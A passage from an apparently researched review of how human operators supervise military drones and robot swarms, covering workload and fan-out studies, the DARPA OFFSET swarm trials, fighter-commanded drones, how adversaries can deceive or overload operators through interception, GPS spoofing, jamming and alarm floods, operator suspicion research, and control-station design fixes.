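Fleets also change size during a mission as vehicles crash, run low on power or join late. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small cut in the number of drones, viewers tended to rate the task as harder than when the number had stayed the same. Jumps of eight or more drones lowered their accuracy. The effects were modest, and a real control station could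 report a missing drone automatically, but the results give reason to doubt that losing two drones immediately leaves an operator with more attention for the rest.

### Limits found in simulators

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots. Chen and colleagues report these results and those of other experiments. The table summarises some of these experiments.

| Study | Vehicles | Operator's task | Result |
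|---|---|---|---|
| Trouvain and Wolf | 2, 4 or 8 ground robots | Inspect sites | More inspections with four than with two, but no further gain with eight |
| Wang and colleagues | 4, 8 or 12 robots | Find victims and steer robots by setting waypoints | Most victims found with eight |
| Olsen and Wood | 18 robots available | Find targets | Fan-out of up to nine in open surroundings and five in cluttered ones |
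| Galster and colleagues | 4, 6 or 8 aircraft | Choose targets and do a second monitoring task | Target choice held up, but monitoring was significantly worse with eight |
| Miller (a model, not an experiment) | Up to 13 aircraft | Authorise weapon release | Overload at 13 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Missiles in flight | Redirect missiles to new targets | Performance fell beyond 16 |

The limits range from four to 16, mainly because the operators had different jobs. The missiles flew themselves, so people only had to choose among them, whereas Wang's participants had to set routes and move cameras. In Galster's experiment, the number of targets affected workload more than the number of aircraft did. A commander deciding how many vehicles to assign to an operator might therefore do better to count the decisions the operator will face per minute.

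Fleet-wide results can also hide idle vehicles. Trouvain and Wolf's participants completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but each robot waited more than twice as long for attention, and people had trouble keeping more than two active at once. Such waits may be acceptable if the robots are cheap and can safely stand still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, and circling while it waits uses fuel and may expose it to enemy fire.

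The surest way to raise the number is to leave more decisions to the computer. Porat and colleagues compared earlier studies and found that an operator who approved each action, known as being in the loop, could control four or five vehicles. The number rose to between eight and 12 only when the operator was on the loop, with just the power to veto.

The higher numbers can come with worse judgement. Chen and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Cummings and Mitchell, also with four simulated aircraft, in which operators who only had a veto destroyed more wrong targets than those with less automation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to complacency. Measuring only fan-out could make the arrangement with the most wrong targets destroyed look like the best one.

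### Four studies with Israeli operators

Most of these experiments used volunteers, but Porat and colleagues worked with experienced Israeli military operators in a laboratory built to resemble a drone control room, and improved the displays between rounds.

Porat and colleagues began with the narrow job of watching for technical faults. Five operators each supervised five simulated aircraft by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators said they could not imagine handling a sixth. The researchers then put all the aircraft on screen together and marked abnormal readings. This cut the check to two minutes, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds.

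With a simpler display, which had a single status icon for each aircraft on a map, the same people could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft. They had taken three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its route, and a new alert cut this to five seconds. Porat and colleagues then added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. With the graphs, operators could find the source of a fault within five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But the number of aircraft they could supervise fell to ten, because they spent more time on diagnosis.

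Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the same five operators took part in every round, although the rounds were at least a month apart. But the time fell from five minutes to two when the operators had a display that made the comparisons for them, and practice would not explain why the number of aircraft later went down.

The limit was much lower when operators had to carry out a mission. Ten operators tracked a moving vehicle through a town, sometimes with one aircraft and sometimes with a linked pair. With the pair, they kept the target locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with one aircraft. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close one. All ten then had to use three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end.

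Three aircraft were manageable when they all watched the same building and the operator had software aids, such as a command that moved the camera automatically through a list of points. Porat and colleagues compared one operator who had these aids with a team of three who did not:

| | Team of three | One operator with aids |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving the building | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspect vehicles | 0% | 0.5% |
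| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 25% | 8% |
| Time to settle into the mission | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The team missed fewer vehicles than the single operator but duplicated more work. The comparison probably understates what a team could do, because only the single operator had the aids. Whether the improvement justifies two extra people depends on the consequences of missing a vehicle, which are far worse if it carries a bomb. With four aircraft, neither arrangement worked well. Single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, while teams of four talked constantly and reported many vehicles several times.

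The last study used a ground vehicle that patrolled a border fence at 7 km/h. With one person driving and another watching the fence, the pair missed 2% of hazards. One person doing both jobs missed 5% and took three times as long to spot a hazard. One person who only watched the cameras of five vehicles missed 3%. If every vehicle still needed its own driver, five vehicles could operate with six people instead of ten. Only three people took part in each of the one-person arrangements, but the results fit the evidence that switching between different kinds of task worsens performance.

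Porat and colleagues concluded that an operator should normally control two aircraft, and three when necessary. They also cite a parallel study of similar urban missions in which adding aircraft beyond four brought almost no further benefit. Commanders would therefore seldom need an interface that let one person control ten aircraft on such missions. In 2007, Hancock and colleagues had already questioned the focus on the ratio of drones to operators, since a person may be able to control many drones without it being a good idea. The engineer John Senders replied that good displays would make controlling many drones both practical and useful, and that the ratio stops mattering if the whole team is treated as a single flexible system. The Israeli results support Hancock on the three-aircraft mission and Senders on fault monitoring, where better displays tripled the number one person could supervise.

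### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested far larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which developed swarms of small robots for fighting in towns. In November 2021 a team led by Raytheon BBN took its swarm to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a report on another system in the programme, describes the exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

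Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Instead of steering robots, the commander started a prepared plan or ordered a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. On most of the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

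A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded speech. An algorithm used these and other data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload. The share rose to 16% during 35 minutes in front of visiting officials, when the commander launched 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once.

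The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened while the commander was trying to restart the system with 30 simulated vehicles and the communications network kept failing, not when the swarm was largest. Later in the same shift, drones began falling out of the sky in high wind while the commander was receiving no position data. Colleagues were asking for the drones to return, but the commander could not give the order until the data came back.

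One commander also reported feeling "red lined" when he or she had to select simulated drones by hand, because the software would have assigned real and simulated drones to the same task. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. On the display, a grey dashed box distinguished a simulated drone from a real one. In both cases the commander lost some of the automation that made a large swarm manageable and had to attend to individual vehicles again.

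The 3% figure is a weak measure of how well one person can supervise a swarm. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they replaced its missing readings with randomly generated ones. Some of these problems could have made overload look rarer than it was. Stress probably made it look more common, since stress raises heart rate, and the commanders mostly rated their own workload lower than the algorithm's estimates.

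A more basic difficulty is that an operator can have a low workload and still supervise poorly. An operator who has not noticed a stranded robot feels no busier, and unnoticed problems were the main source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. To measure how well the commander supervised the swarm, Adams and colleagues would have had to record how long robots waited for help, or run the same missions with different numbers of robots and commanders. In the final shift, two commanders did divide the town between them. The one whose workload the researchers measured stayed below the overload threshold throughout, but network and logging failures make that shift hard to compare with the others.

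The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger, revived drones that the mock enemy had disabled, and passed on messages. Many specialists had doubted that one person could direct about a hundred robots. The trials showed that it is possible with this support, but not that an army could run the swarm with only one person. Adams was cautious about applying the result to delivery drones, and in a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* she called it a first step towards collecting more data.

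### Drones commanded from a fighter

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to command drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, while flying their own aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to command them from the air. Work on the controls has so far concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens built into the cockpit.

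In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled one of these drones in flight for the first time. According to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), the pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, the test version of the FQ-44, and its software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The drones had flown with fighters in the summer, but the fighters had not controlled them. The October flight showed that the connection works and that a pilot can use it, but it could not show how many drones a pilot can manage because it involved only one.

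Officials and companies have proposed between three and eight drones per fighter, and Trevithick could not establish which number the Air Force now expects. The Israeli results are a poor guide because those operators controlled cameras from the ground and had no aircraft of their own to fly. A fan-out calculation with invented figures gives a rough idea of what the proposals would require. If flying and fighting take up 60% of a pilot's time, the remaining 40% is left for the drones. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention whenever the pilot checks on it, a pilot can supervise three only if each can operate on its own for over three minutes between checks. With eight drones, the gap between checks is nine and a half minutes, which may be longer than an air battle lasts.

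On 1 December, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that operators were already mentally overwhelmed. Once all the sensors and drones are connected, he said, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". He wants the controls to be like a phone, very complex inside but simple to use, so that a pilot in combat faces only fairly simple decisions. He offered no measurements, but his job is to buy these systems, so his warning is more credible than an opponent's would be.

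Simpler decisions would shorten the time each drone must operate alone. If each visit took five seconds instead of 30, each of eight drones would need to operate alone for only about a minute and a half at a time. But an operator may be able to approve an attack in five seconds without having time to check that the drone has chosen the right target. Cropsey also wants the trial and error to take place in simulators before pilots risk their lives. There, researchers could vary the number of drones and count the wrong targets as well as the hits.

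## How can an adversary exploit the operator, and can operators notice?

Cropsey warned about the US Air Force's own sensors and drones overwhelming people with data. An enemy can deliberately add to the overload. It can also exploit the habits that lead to accidents, such as believing a plausible reading or ignoring an alarm that is usually false.

One way to compare attacks on unmanned vehicles is by their effect on the operator. Radio interference, for example, may leave one operator with a blank screen and another with a picture that looks normal but is false. The table lists five ways an attack can affect the operator.

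| Route | What happens to the operator | What the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | An adversary sees what the operator sees | Usually nothing |
| Falsifying | The screen shows something untrue | A mismatch with another source, if there is one |
| Cutting off | Data stop arriving, or commands stop getting through | The interruption, but not necessarily its cause |
| Flooding | More data or alarms arrive than the operator can check | A heavier workload |
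| Striking | An attack kills, injures or drives out the crew | The attack itself, often too late |

An adversary can tamper with a drone and its operator's display at the same time. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario, written for an experiment, in which hostile software changes a drone's route and alters the display so that the pilot does not see the aircraft leaving its course.

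### Watching the operator's screen

In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that insurgents in Iraq had intercepted video from US drones. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi (2017), in *The Vulnerable Architecture of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, write that the US military documented several such cases involving Predators. They also list a case in which the United States and Britain gained access to video from Israeli drones. They judge that even individuals without the resources of a state could intercept such video, and that encrypting the link is the likely defence.

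The Predator crews had no way to notice the interception, because copying the video changes nothing on the crew's screen. Their actions didn't cause it either, so it was a weakness of the data link rather than an interface vulnerability. It still matters to operators, because an adversary who sees the video knows where the camera is pointing and can hide or leave. By watching for long enough, the adversary may also learn how crews react, as the one in the valley example had to do before choosing where to interrupt the position reports.

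*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviews official security tests of new weapon systems. In one test, the testers took over the operators' terminals. They could see the operators' screens live, disrupt the system and observe how the operators responded. The report provides evidence of how military operators react to intruders, but it does not name the systems, so it cannot show how well any particular drone would resist an intrusion.

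### Showing the operator something false

Another test team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A false position or altitude would be harder to notice than such an obvious sign of tampering, because operators expect those readings to change.

The best-known possible case is the loss of an RQ-170, a US reconnaissance drone, in late 2011. It disappeared over Iran and reappeared about a week later, intact and in Iranian hands. Iran claimed to have brought it down by GPS spoofing, which means sending false satellite-navigation signals so that a vehicle miscalculates its position. The competing explanation is that a malfunction brought it down.

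The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) states that the loss underscored fears of spoofing but did not prove them. It reports that in June 2012, at White Sands, New Mexico, the engineer Todd Humphreys and his students repeatedly took over the navigation of a small hovering drone from about a kilometre away. The Department of Homeland Security had invited them to the demonstration. The university calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer an unmanned aircraft.

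The demonstration makes the Iranian claim somewhat more credible, because it showed that such an attack was possible. But the team imitated civil GPS signals, whereas military receivers can use encrypted ones. The target was also a small drone hovering at a test range, which is very different from a military aircraft on an intelligence mission. The public evidence does not settle whether the Iranian account is true, though later papers on spoofing sometimes repeat it as fact.

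Designers would draw different lessons from the two explanations. If Iran spoofed the aircraft, its operators' map may have looked normal but shown the aircraft in the wrong place, and they needed an independent check on its position. If the aircraft lost its link or broke down, they needed a clear warning that this had happened.

### Interruptions and constant alarms

Jamming blocks a radio link with interference. Jamming is common enough in Ukraine that some drones have software to navigate through it, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. An operator will notice that the picture has frozen or that the vehicle no longer responds, but a broken antenna can have the same effect.

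Operators may mistake such an interruption for an ordinary fault. In one test that GAO reviewed, testers rebooted a weapon system, briefly leaving it unable to carry out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. The crews at Nogales, whose consoles often locked up, would probably have taken a deliberate lockup for another fault. Making a control station more reliable would therefore also make attacks on it easier to notice.

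The best evidence on flooding also comes from these tests. In one, an intruder alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it, so the testers did not need to flood them with warnings. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi see a similar risk in two camera systems for drones, Gorgon Stare, with 12 high-resolution cameras, and ARGUS, with 92. They argue that so many images could make it nearly impossible for an operator to tell whether an attack was under way. They offer no measurements, and they assume that one operator has to watch all the images.

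Some weapon programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. Test organisations replied that an adversary would have more time and money. One test team had only 41 hours with a system, while an adversary could spend months or years on it. This dispute matters more for estimating how easily someone could break in than for judging the operators' reactions, since they would have seen the same crash and the same red light however the intruder got in.

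### Attacking the crew

Since 2024 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front line, including drone operators. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. The article does not name the first brigade or say how many of the operators were dead, wounded or withdrawn. The 70% figure is a poor guide to ordinary losses because it is a maximum for one week and comes from an article about what is pushing Ukraine towards autonomous weapons.

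The cases do show that an unmanned aircraft can still have a crew within the enemy's reach. A crew with a short-range radio and its vehicles and antennas must stay fairly close to the fighting, where no display will protect them. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country. That would make the operators safer, but a longer link could cause some of the delays and dropouts that crews experience when flying by satellite.

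### Fault or attack?

To recognise an attack, an operator has to do more than notice that something is wrong. The operators in the reboot test saw the crash but gave it an innocent explanation. In 2014 Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield proposed a theory of what makes people suspicious of information technology, which Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017), in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, summarise in a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory. By their definition, a person is suspicious when three things are true at once:

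1. The person is uncertain about the information.
2. The person is actively thinking about what might explain it.
3. The person perceives that someone may intend harm.

Suppose a drone's camera shows a river where the map shows a town. An operator who is puzzled and looks for a fault in the map meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is likely to use the checklist for a faulty display. Operators who decide without checking that the enemy has taken over the aircraft are not suspicious in this sense either, because they are not uncertain. Calhoun and colleagues regard such irrational certainty as paranoia. It could lead an operator to abandon a mission because of a software error.

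Researchers measure suspicion with questionnaires. One consists of 20 statements about a task the person has just done, such as "I was suspicious of things during the event." Another measures how prone people are to suspicion in general. People read about everyday situations, such as a computer that suddenly runs slowly, and rate how closely various reactions match their own. In a survey of more than 500 students, those who were more prone to suspicion also tended to score higher on paranoia and neuroticism, as the researchers expected. Choosing operators for their suspicious nature might therefore also select some who see attacks where there are none.

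In experiments, people become more suspicious when they encounter discrepancies in the information they receive. To detect a discrepancy, an operator needs a second source to compare with the first.

### Checking the map against the camera

Many military drones already carry a camera, which can help operators notice a false GPS signal. The signal can put the aircraft in the wrong place on the map, but it does not change the camera image. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, proposed that operators compare the image with the map, and tested the idea in a simulator.

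The 36 participants were between 19 and 34 years old, and half had little video game experience. Each completed two 18-minute sessions, in which they sent simulated aircraft to a series of targets, counted the road junctions there and kept the aircraft out of hazardous areas. One session had three aircraft and six alerts about a possible spoofing attack, and the other had six aircraft and nine alerts. Of the 15 alerts, eight were real and seven were false. In a real attack, the aircraft turned well away from its course, and the alert appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. After each alert, participants had to decide whether to override the aircraft and send it home.

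The participants had completed a tutorial and a practice session but had no special training in detecting attacks. They recognised 78% of the real attacks and dismissed 84% of the false alarms. In about two-thirds of the sessions, they judged at least 80% of the alerts correctly. Even so, twelve participants lost at least one aircraft to the simulated attacker.

Doubling the number of aircraft did not significantly affect how well people judged the alerts, possibly because each alert showed people when to look and at which aircraft. Damage from hazards, however, more than tripled. Judging alerts did not measurably harm performance on the counting task, but people who spent longer counting judged fewer alerts correctly.

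People who took longer over the alerts were also less accurate. The researchers saw this as a sign that early detection is better, but difficult cases probably take longer and lead to more mistakes, so telling operators to hurry might not help.

Participants most often checked an aircraft's position against unusual road patterns, which made up 59% of the landmarks they used. Judgements based on road patterns were also the most accurate, with 86% correct, compared with about 80% for coastlines and distinctive buildings. Over a desert or open sea, operators would have much less to compare. Zhu and colleagues identified two main strategies for checking, but found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

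The method depends on the camera picture being genuine. In Kim and colleagues' scenario, the attacker also alters the display, so an operator might compare one false source with another. Each attack in the experiment also came with an alert, so the results show that people can judge a warning fairly well, but not that they would have noticed the attack without one.

### When most alerts are false

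Just over half of the alerts in the experiment were real. In service the share would probably be much lower, because attacks are rare and a detector runs all the time. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 alerts if operators were as accurate as the participants.

| Share of alerts that are real | Attacks recognised | Attacks dismissed | False alarms taken for attacks | "Attack" judgements that are right |
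|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 15, as in the experiment | 416 | 117 | 75 | 85% |
| 1 in 20 | 39 | 11 | 152 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 2 | 158 | 5% |

If one alert in 20 is real, 1,000 alerts include 50 real attacks, and operators recognise 78% of them, or 39. They also wrongly accept 16% of the 950 false alarms, or 152. They therefore send home 191 aircraft, of which only 39 are under attack. The operators are no worse at the task than before, but they have far more false alarms to misjudge. Most of the tank detector's alerts were false for the same reason.

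Even if a judgement of "attack" has only a 20% chance of being right, sending the aircraft home still makes sense when losing it would be more than about four times as bad as abandoning the mission. This would often be true of an expensive reconnaissance aircraft but seldom of a cheap quadcopter.

Operators might respond to so many false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they call anything an attack. The participants' combined results give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, compared with 3 for the accurate aid described earlier. Under the standard model behind d′, operators with a sensitivity of 1.8 who mistook only 2% of false alarms for attacks would recognise only about 39% of real attacks. If one alert in 20 were real, about half of their "attack" judgements would be right. Reducing both missed attacks and false alarms would require better evidence.

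False alarms could also help an adversary directly. If crews recall an aircraft whenever they believe an alert, enough convincing false alerts would keep aircraft away from an area even if the adversary never captured one.

### Attacks without an alert

A detector will also miss some attacks. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) examines what operators do when this happens. Thirty-two Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios, with help from a "Sentinel", a program that monitors for cyberattacks. In some scenarios the Sentinel gave a false alarm, and in others it missed an attack.

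The researchers rated 95.3% of the officers' responses to false alarms as highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, the officers grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. The researchers rated 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and 21.9% as showing over-reliance on the system.

These percentages are consistent with 64 responses to each kind of event, or two per officer. That would mean 61 good responses to false alarms, and 11 less desirable and 14 over-reliant responses to attacks without an alert. If no response was counted as both less desirable and over-reliant, the other 39 of the 64, or 61%, were satisfactory. The gap between 95% and 61% is large, but it comes from only a few scenarios, and others might have been easier or harder.

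Greater suspicion was correlated with worse performance, which the researchers measured by decision quality and decision time. This may not be a reason to discourage suspicion, because the difficulty of the scenarios could explain the correlation. The officers became more suspicious when there was an attack but not when there was only a false alert, so the scenarios that raised suspicion were also the harder ones. A stronger test would make a randomly chosen group of officers suspicious and then give everyone the same scenario.

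The published accounts of this research also seem to disagree about response time, so whether suspicion slows operators down is still an open question. According to the 2019 article, the officers were slower to respond to attacks without an alert, and these attacks also made them more suspicious. But Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean that more suspicious operators were faster. A conference paper by Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017), *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, confirms that suspicion went with poorer decisions and reports that performance was strongly correlated with response time. Perhaps some of the analyses scored time so that a faster response earned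 a higher number, which would reverse the sign of the correlation.

In all three accounts, an alert alone did not make the officers suspicious. According to Gay, an alert can prompt operators to search more widely for information, and what they find may then make them suspicious. This response is roughly what a designer would want and is the opposite of automation bias.

The officers in this experiment had a Sentinel, so they knew that attacks were possible. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether pilots notice an attack unprompted. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna, a small crewed aircraft, on three flights with false readings and no alarm. On the first flight, a pilot who trusted the readings would end up at the wrong airport. On the second, an approach in bad weather,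 the readings gave a false speed and pointed towards the wrong runway. On the third, the speed appeared to fall to zero soon after take-off.

The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. At first, all of them seemed to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, even though a questionnaire before the flights had asked about their trust in GPS and their understanding of its risks. In terms of suspicion theory, they were uncertain and looking for explanations, but did not consider that someone might be deceiving them.

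That first assumption was reasonable. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure rather than GPS, so a pilot whose indicated airspeed drops to zero would suspect the instrument. The flight to the wrong airport was a fairer test of spoofing, but the simulator could not falsify the moving map, which still showed the aircraft's true position. An attack that also changed the map would have given the pilots fewer signs that something was wrong.

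The least experienced group took 52 seconds on average and the most experienced 42. The test used by Durieux and colleagues does not support their claim that experience had a highly significant effect. Its result, 221.9, is exactly the value produced by comparing the labels of the three experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times, and that comparison cannot show whether experience matters. The ten-second difference may be real, but with seven pilots in one group and nine in the other, it could also be chance. The researchers describe the study as a preliminary step.

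### Who notices, and what they do next

Stutts's Auburn University dissertation, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), compared aviators, gamers and non-gamers as they controlled several simulated aircraft through the same interface. The non-gamers did worse than the other two groups, whose results were generally comparable. Whatever their background, participants needed significantly more time to respond to cyber events, and the demands of their other tasks affected how accurately they responded.

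In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, participants with more gaming experience judged alerts more accurately. The two who played every day made no mistakes. Games may train people to compare several moving pictures quickly, or people who are already good at this may be more likely to play them. Either explanation would be a reason to consider recruiting gamers, but only the first would be a reason to train operators with games.

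Stutts suggests the results could inform discussion of the US Navy's requirement that operators of its larger drones train in crewed aircraft. The results are some evidence against the requirement, but flight training may have benefits that such an experiment does not measure. In the Cessna study, for instance, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make radio contact when they were unsure. That contact might have exposed the deception, for example if an air traffic controller noticed that the aircraft's radar position did not match the pilot's.

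Operators who notice an attack may still not know how to respond. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier research at the University of Virginia, which found that operators without dedicated orientation did not respond in time or choose remedies reliably, even after an attack had been detected. They were unfamiliar with cyberattacks, with the technology for recovering from them, and with the possibility that the attacker would react to the recovery within moments. In one of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, operators noticed the testers' intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, operators needed outside help to restore the system.

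Kim and colleagues planned a further experiment on how pilots choose a remedy. A single pilot would search for injured troops with one or two small drones, with limited time and battery power. The Sentinel would suggest ways to recover from an attack and estimate how long each would take and how well the system would work afterwards. The pilot could accept a suggestion, choose something else, such as landing the aircraft, or ignore the alert. Three of the 12 scenarios covered each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert, so the Sentinel would miss as many attacks as it detected.

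SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), from a Pentagon-sponsored university research centre, describes the Virginia team's later design of the experiment, with pilots from the Air Force Institute of Technology. The team argues that conventional military training suits well-defined procedures, whereas cyberattacks are rare, varied and liable to change during a mission. They want operators to stay appropriately suspicious even without an alert, and think simulator practice could teach this.

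However, the pilots in that experiment also received an introduction to cyberattacks before they began. This makes the results a poor guide to whether a crew would notice an attack on an ordinary day, though such an introduction is sensible when the aim is to train people or to study how they choose a remedy. Researchers could test whether crews notice by hiding a single attack in weeks of routine simulator training, with no alert or advance warning, and recording what the crew thought was wrong. Such a test would be slow and expensive because each crew could be surprised only once.

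## Which design changes have been shown to help?

An air force has to train each new operator, but it can improve a control station once for everyone who uses it. The table lists the main improvements specialists have proposed and the best kind of evidence for each. Of these, only automatic landing has a record in military service that analysts can compare with that of manual landing.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Best evidence |
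|---|---|---|
| Workstation standards | Awkward screens, keyboards and controls | Survey of operators |
| Guards and matched controls | Slips, and controls left in the wrong position at handover | Flight test of a small civilian drone |
| Automatic landing | Mistakes in landing by hand | Military accident records |
| Displays that explain the automation | Not knowing what the machine is doing or why | Simulator experiments |
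| Pre-agreed plans, or "plays" | Too many separate commands | Field exercise with no comparison group |
| Automation that adapts to workload | Overload | Simulator experiments |
| Automatic command checks | Valid commands given at the wrong moment | Software simulation |

### Standards for the workstation

Many control stations now resemble office computers. In *Heterogeneous Design Approach for Ground Control Stations to Marginalize Human Factors Mishaps*, Waraich (2013) asked whether the stations' designers could therefore use ANSI/HFES-100, an American standard for office workstations. The standard specifies how to design displays, keyboards, mice and similar devices to suit their users.

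Operators of 20 US military control stations told Waraich which devices they used. The standard covered 125 of the 127 devices, and the other two were gamepads. Operators also rated how closely each device resembled its office equivalent, and most devices received full or nearly full marks. Joysticks scored lowest, especially in emergencies. Waraich attributes their low scores to satellite delay, which makes the aircraft respond late, so operators have to move the stick more carefully.

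These results show that the standard could apply to control stations, but not that applying it would prevent accidents. The part Waraich used covers hardware, such as the angle of a keyboard, and not how many menus a pilot must open to switch off the autopilot. By his figures, human factors contribute to up to 69% of mishaps, and poorly designed input and display devices account for up to a quarter of those. Even a standard that solved every such problem would therefore prevent at most about 17% of mishaps.

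Researchers would need to compare stations that follow a human factors standard with stations that do not to find out whether the standard helps. Waraich could not make this comparison because he interviewed the managers and engineers behind 24 stations, and none had applied any such standard.

A more ambitious standard would make different aircraft work the same way. *Design of a Common UAS Operator Interface* (Alicia, Plumlee and colleagues, 2009), a US Navy study, compared the tasks of Predator and Global Hawk operators. All 28 emergency tasks were the same. During handovers, the operators shared 29 tasks, out of 43 for the Predator and 40 for the Global Hawk. The study therefore proposed a common interface with extra modules for each aircraft. This might help pilots who change aircraft, as the Nogales pilot had, but any flaw in the interface would affect every fleet.

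Two experts who reviewed the proposal wanted physical switches for altitude, speed and heading, menus no more than one layer deep where possible, and a button that always brought back the main flight display. They also suggested a coloured border around the screen to show the current mode. Nobody tested these ideas in the study. The border is the least certain to help, given how often airline pilots missed changes on their mode indicators.

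### Guards, matched controls and automatic landing

A guard, such as a cover or a required second action, makes a control harder to operate by accident. In the Seychelles accident, the notch on the fuel lever was too weak a guard, but the operator missed the extra trigger step for the landing gear. Guards are therefore better suited to commands that crews seldom need, such as stopping the engine in flight, than to ones they need on every landing.

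At a handover, the station could block the transfer until the levers match, as Carrigan and colleagues suggested after the Nogales crash. Designers could also remove the need to match them, as Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) did in *HIFuzz* for search-and-rescue drones they had developed.

The drones normally flew themselves, but a pilot could take over with a hand controller. The autopilot would start the motors only if the throttle was fully down. If the pilot took over with the throttle still down, the drone would drop to the ground. Pilots therefore had to move the throttle to neutral during every take-off. They almost always remembered, but while supervising several drones they often set it slightly wrong. In spring 2023, a throttle just above neutral contributed to a drone climbing to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

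The team reprogrammed the drones to take off with the throttle in neutral, which removed a step that pilots could get wrong, and added alerts for a wrong throttle position. A reminder would have done little, because pilots already remembered the step. A field test confirmed that the fix worked, but one test cannot show how much safer the drones became.

Automatic landing removes a series of steps, and the experts whom Alicia and colleagues consulted recommended it more strongly than anything else. Of the early Predator mishaps that the study cites, 67% happened during landing. Human error contributed to 75% of those, and in 81% of the landings with human error, the nose wheel touched down first. Multiplying these figures suggests that nose-wheel-first landings involving human error accounted for about 41% of all the Predator mishaps.

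Human factors were involved in a smaller share of accidents with the Army's Shadow, which lands automatically, than with the Hunter, which an operator lands manually. But the Shadow's landing system failed in a quarter of its accidents, so automatic landing replaced some human errors with machine errors. These figures are shares of accidents, not rates per landing, so they cannot show which landing method was safer.

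### Showing what the machine is doing

In 2014 Jessie Chen, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of what an automated system should show its operator. It has three layers, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An aircraft avoiding a storm might show the following:

1. **Status:** it is turning north to go around the storm.
2. **Reasoning:** the storm is too high to fly over, and there is enough fuel for the detour.
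3. **Expected outcome:** it will arrive 12 minutes late, and there is an 80% chance that the storm will stay clear of the new route.

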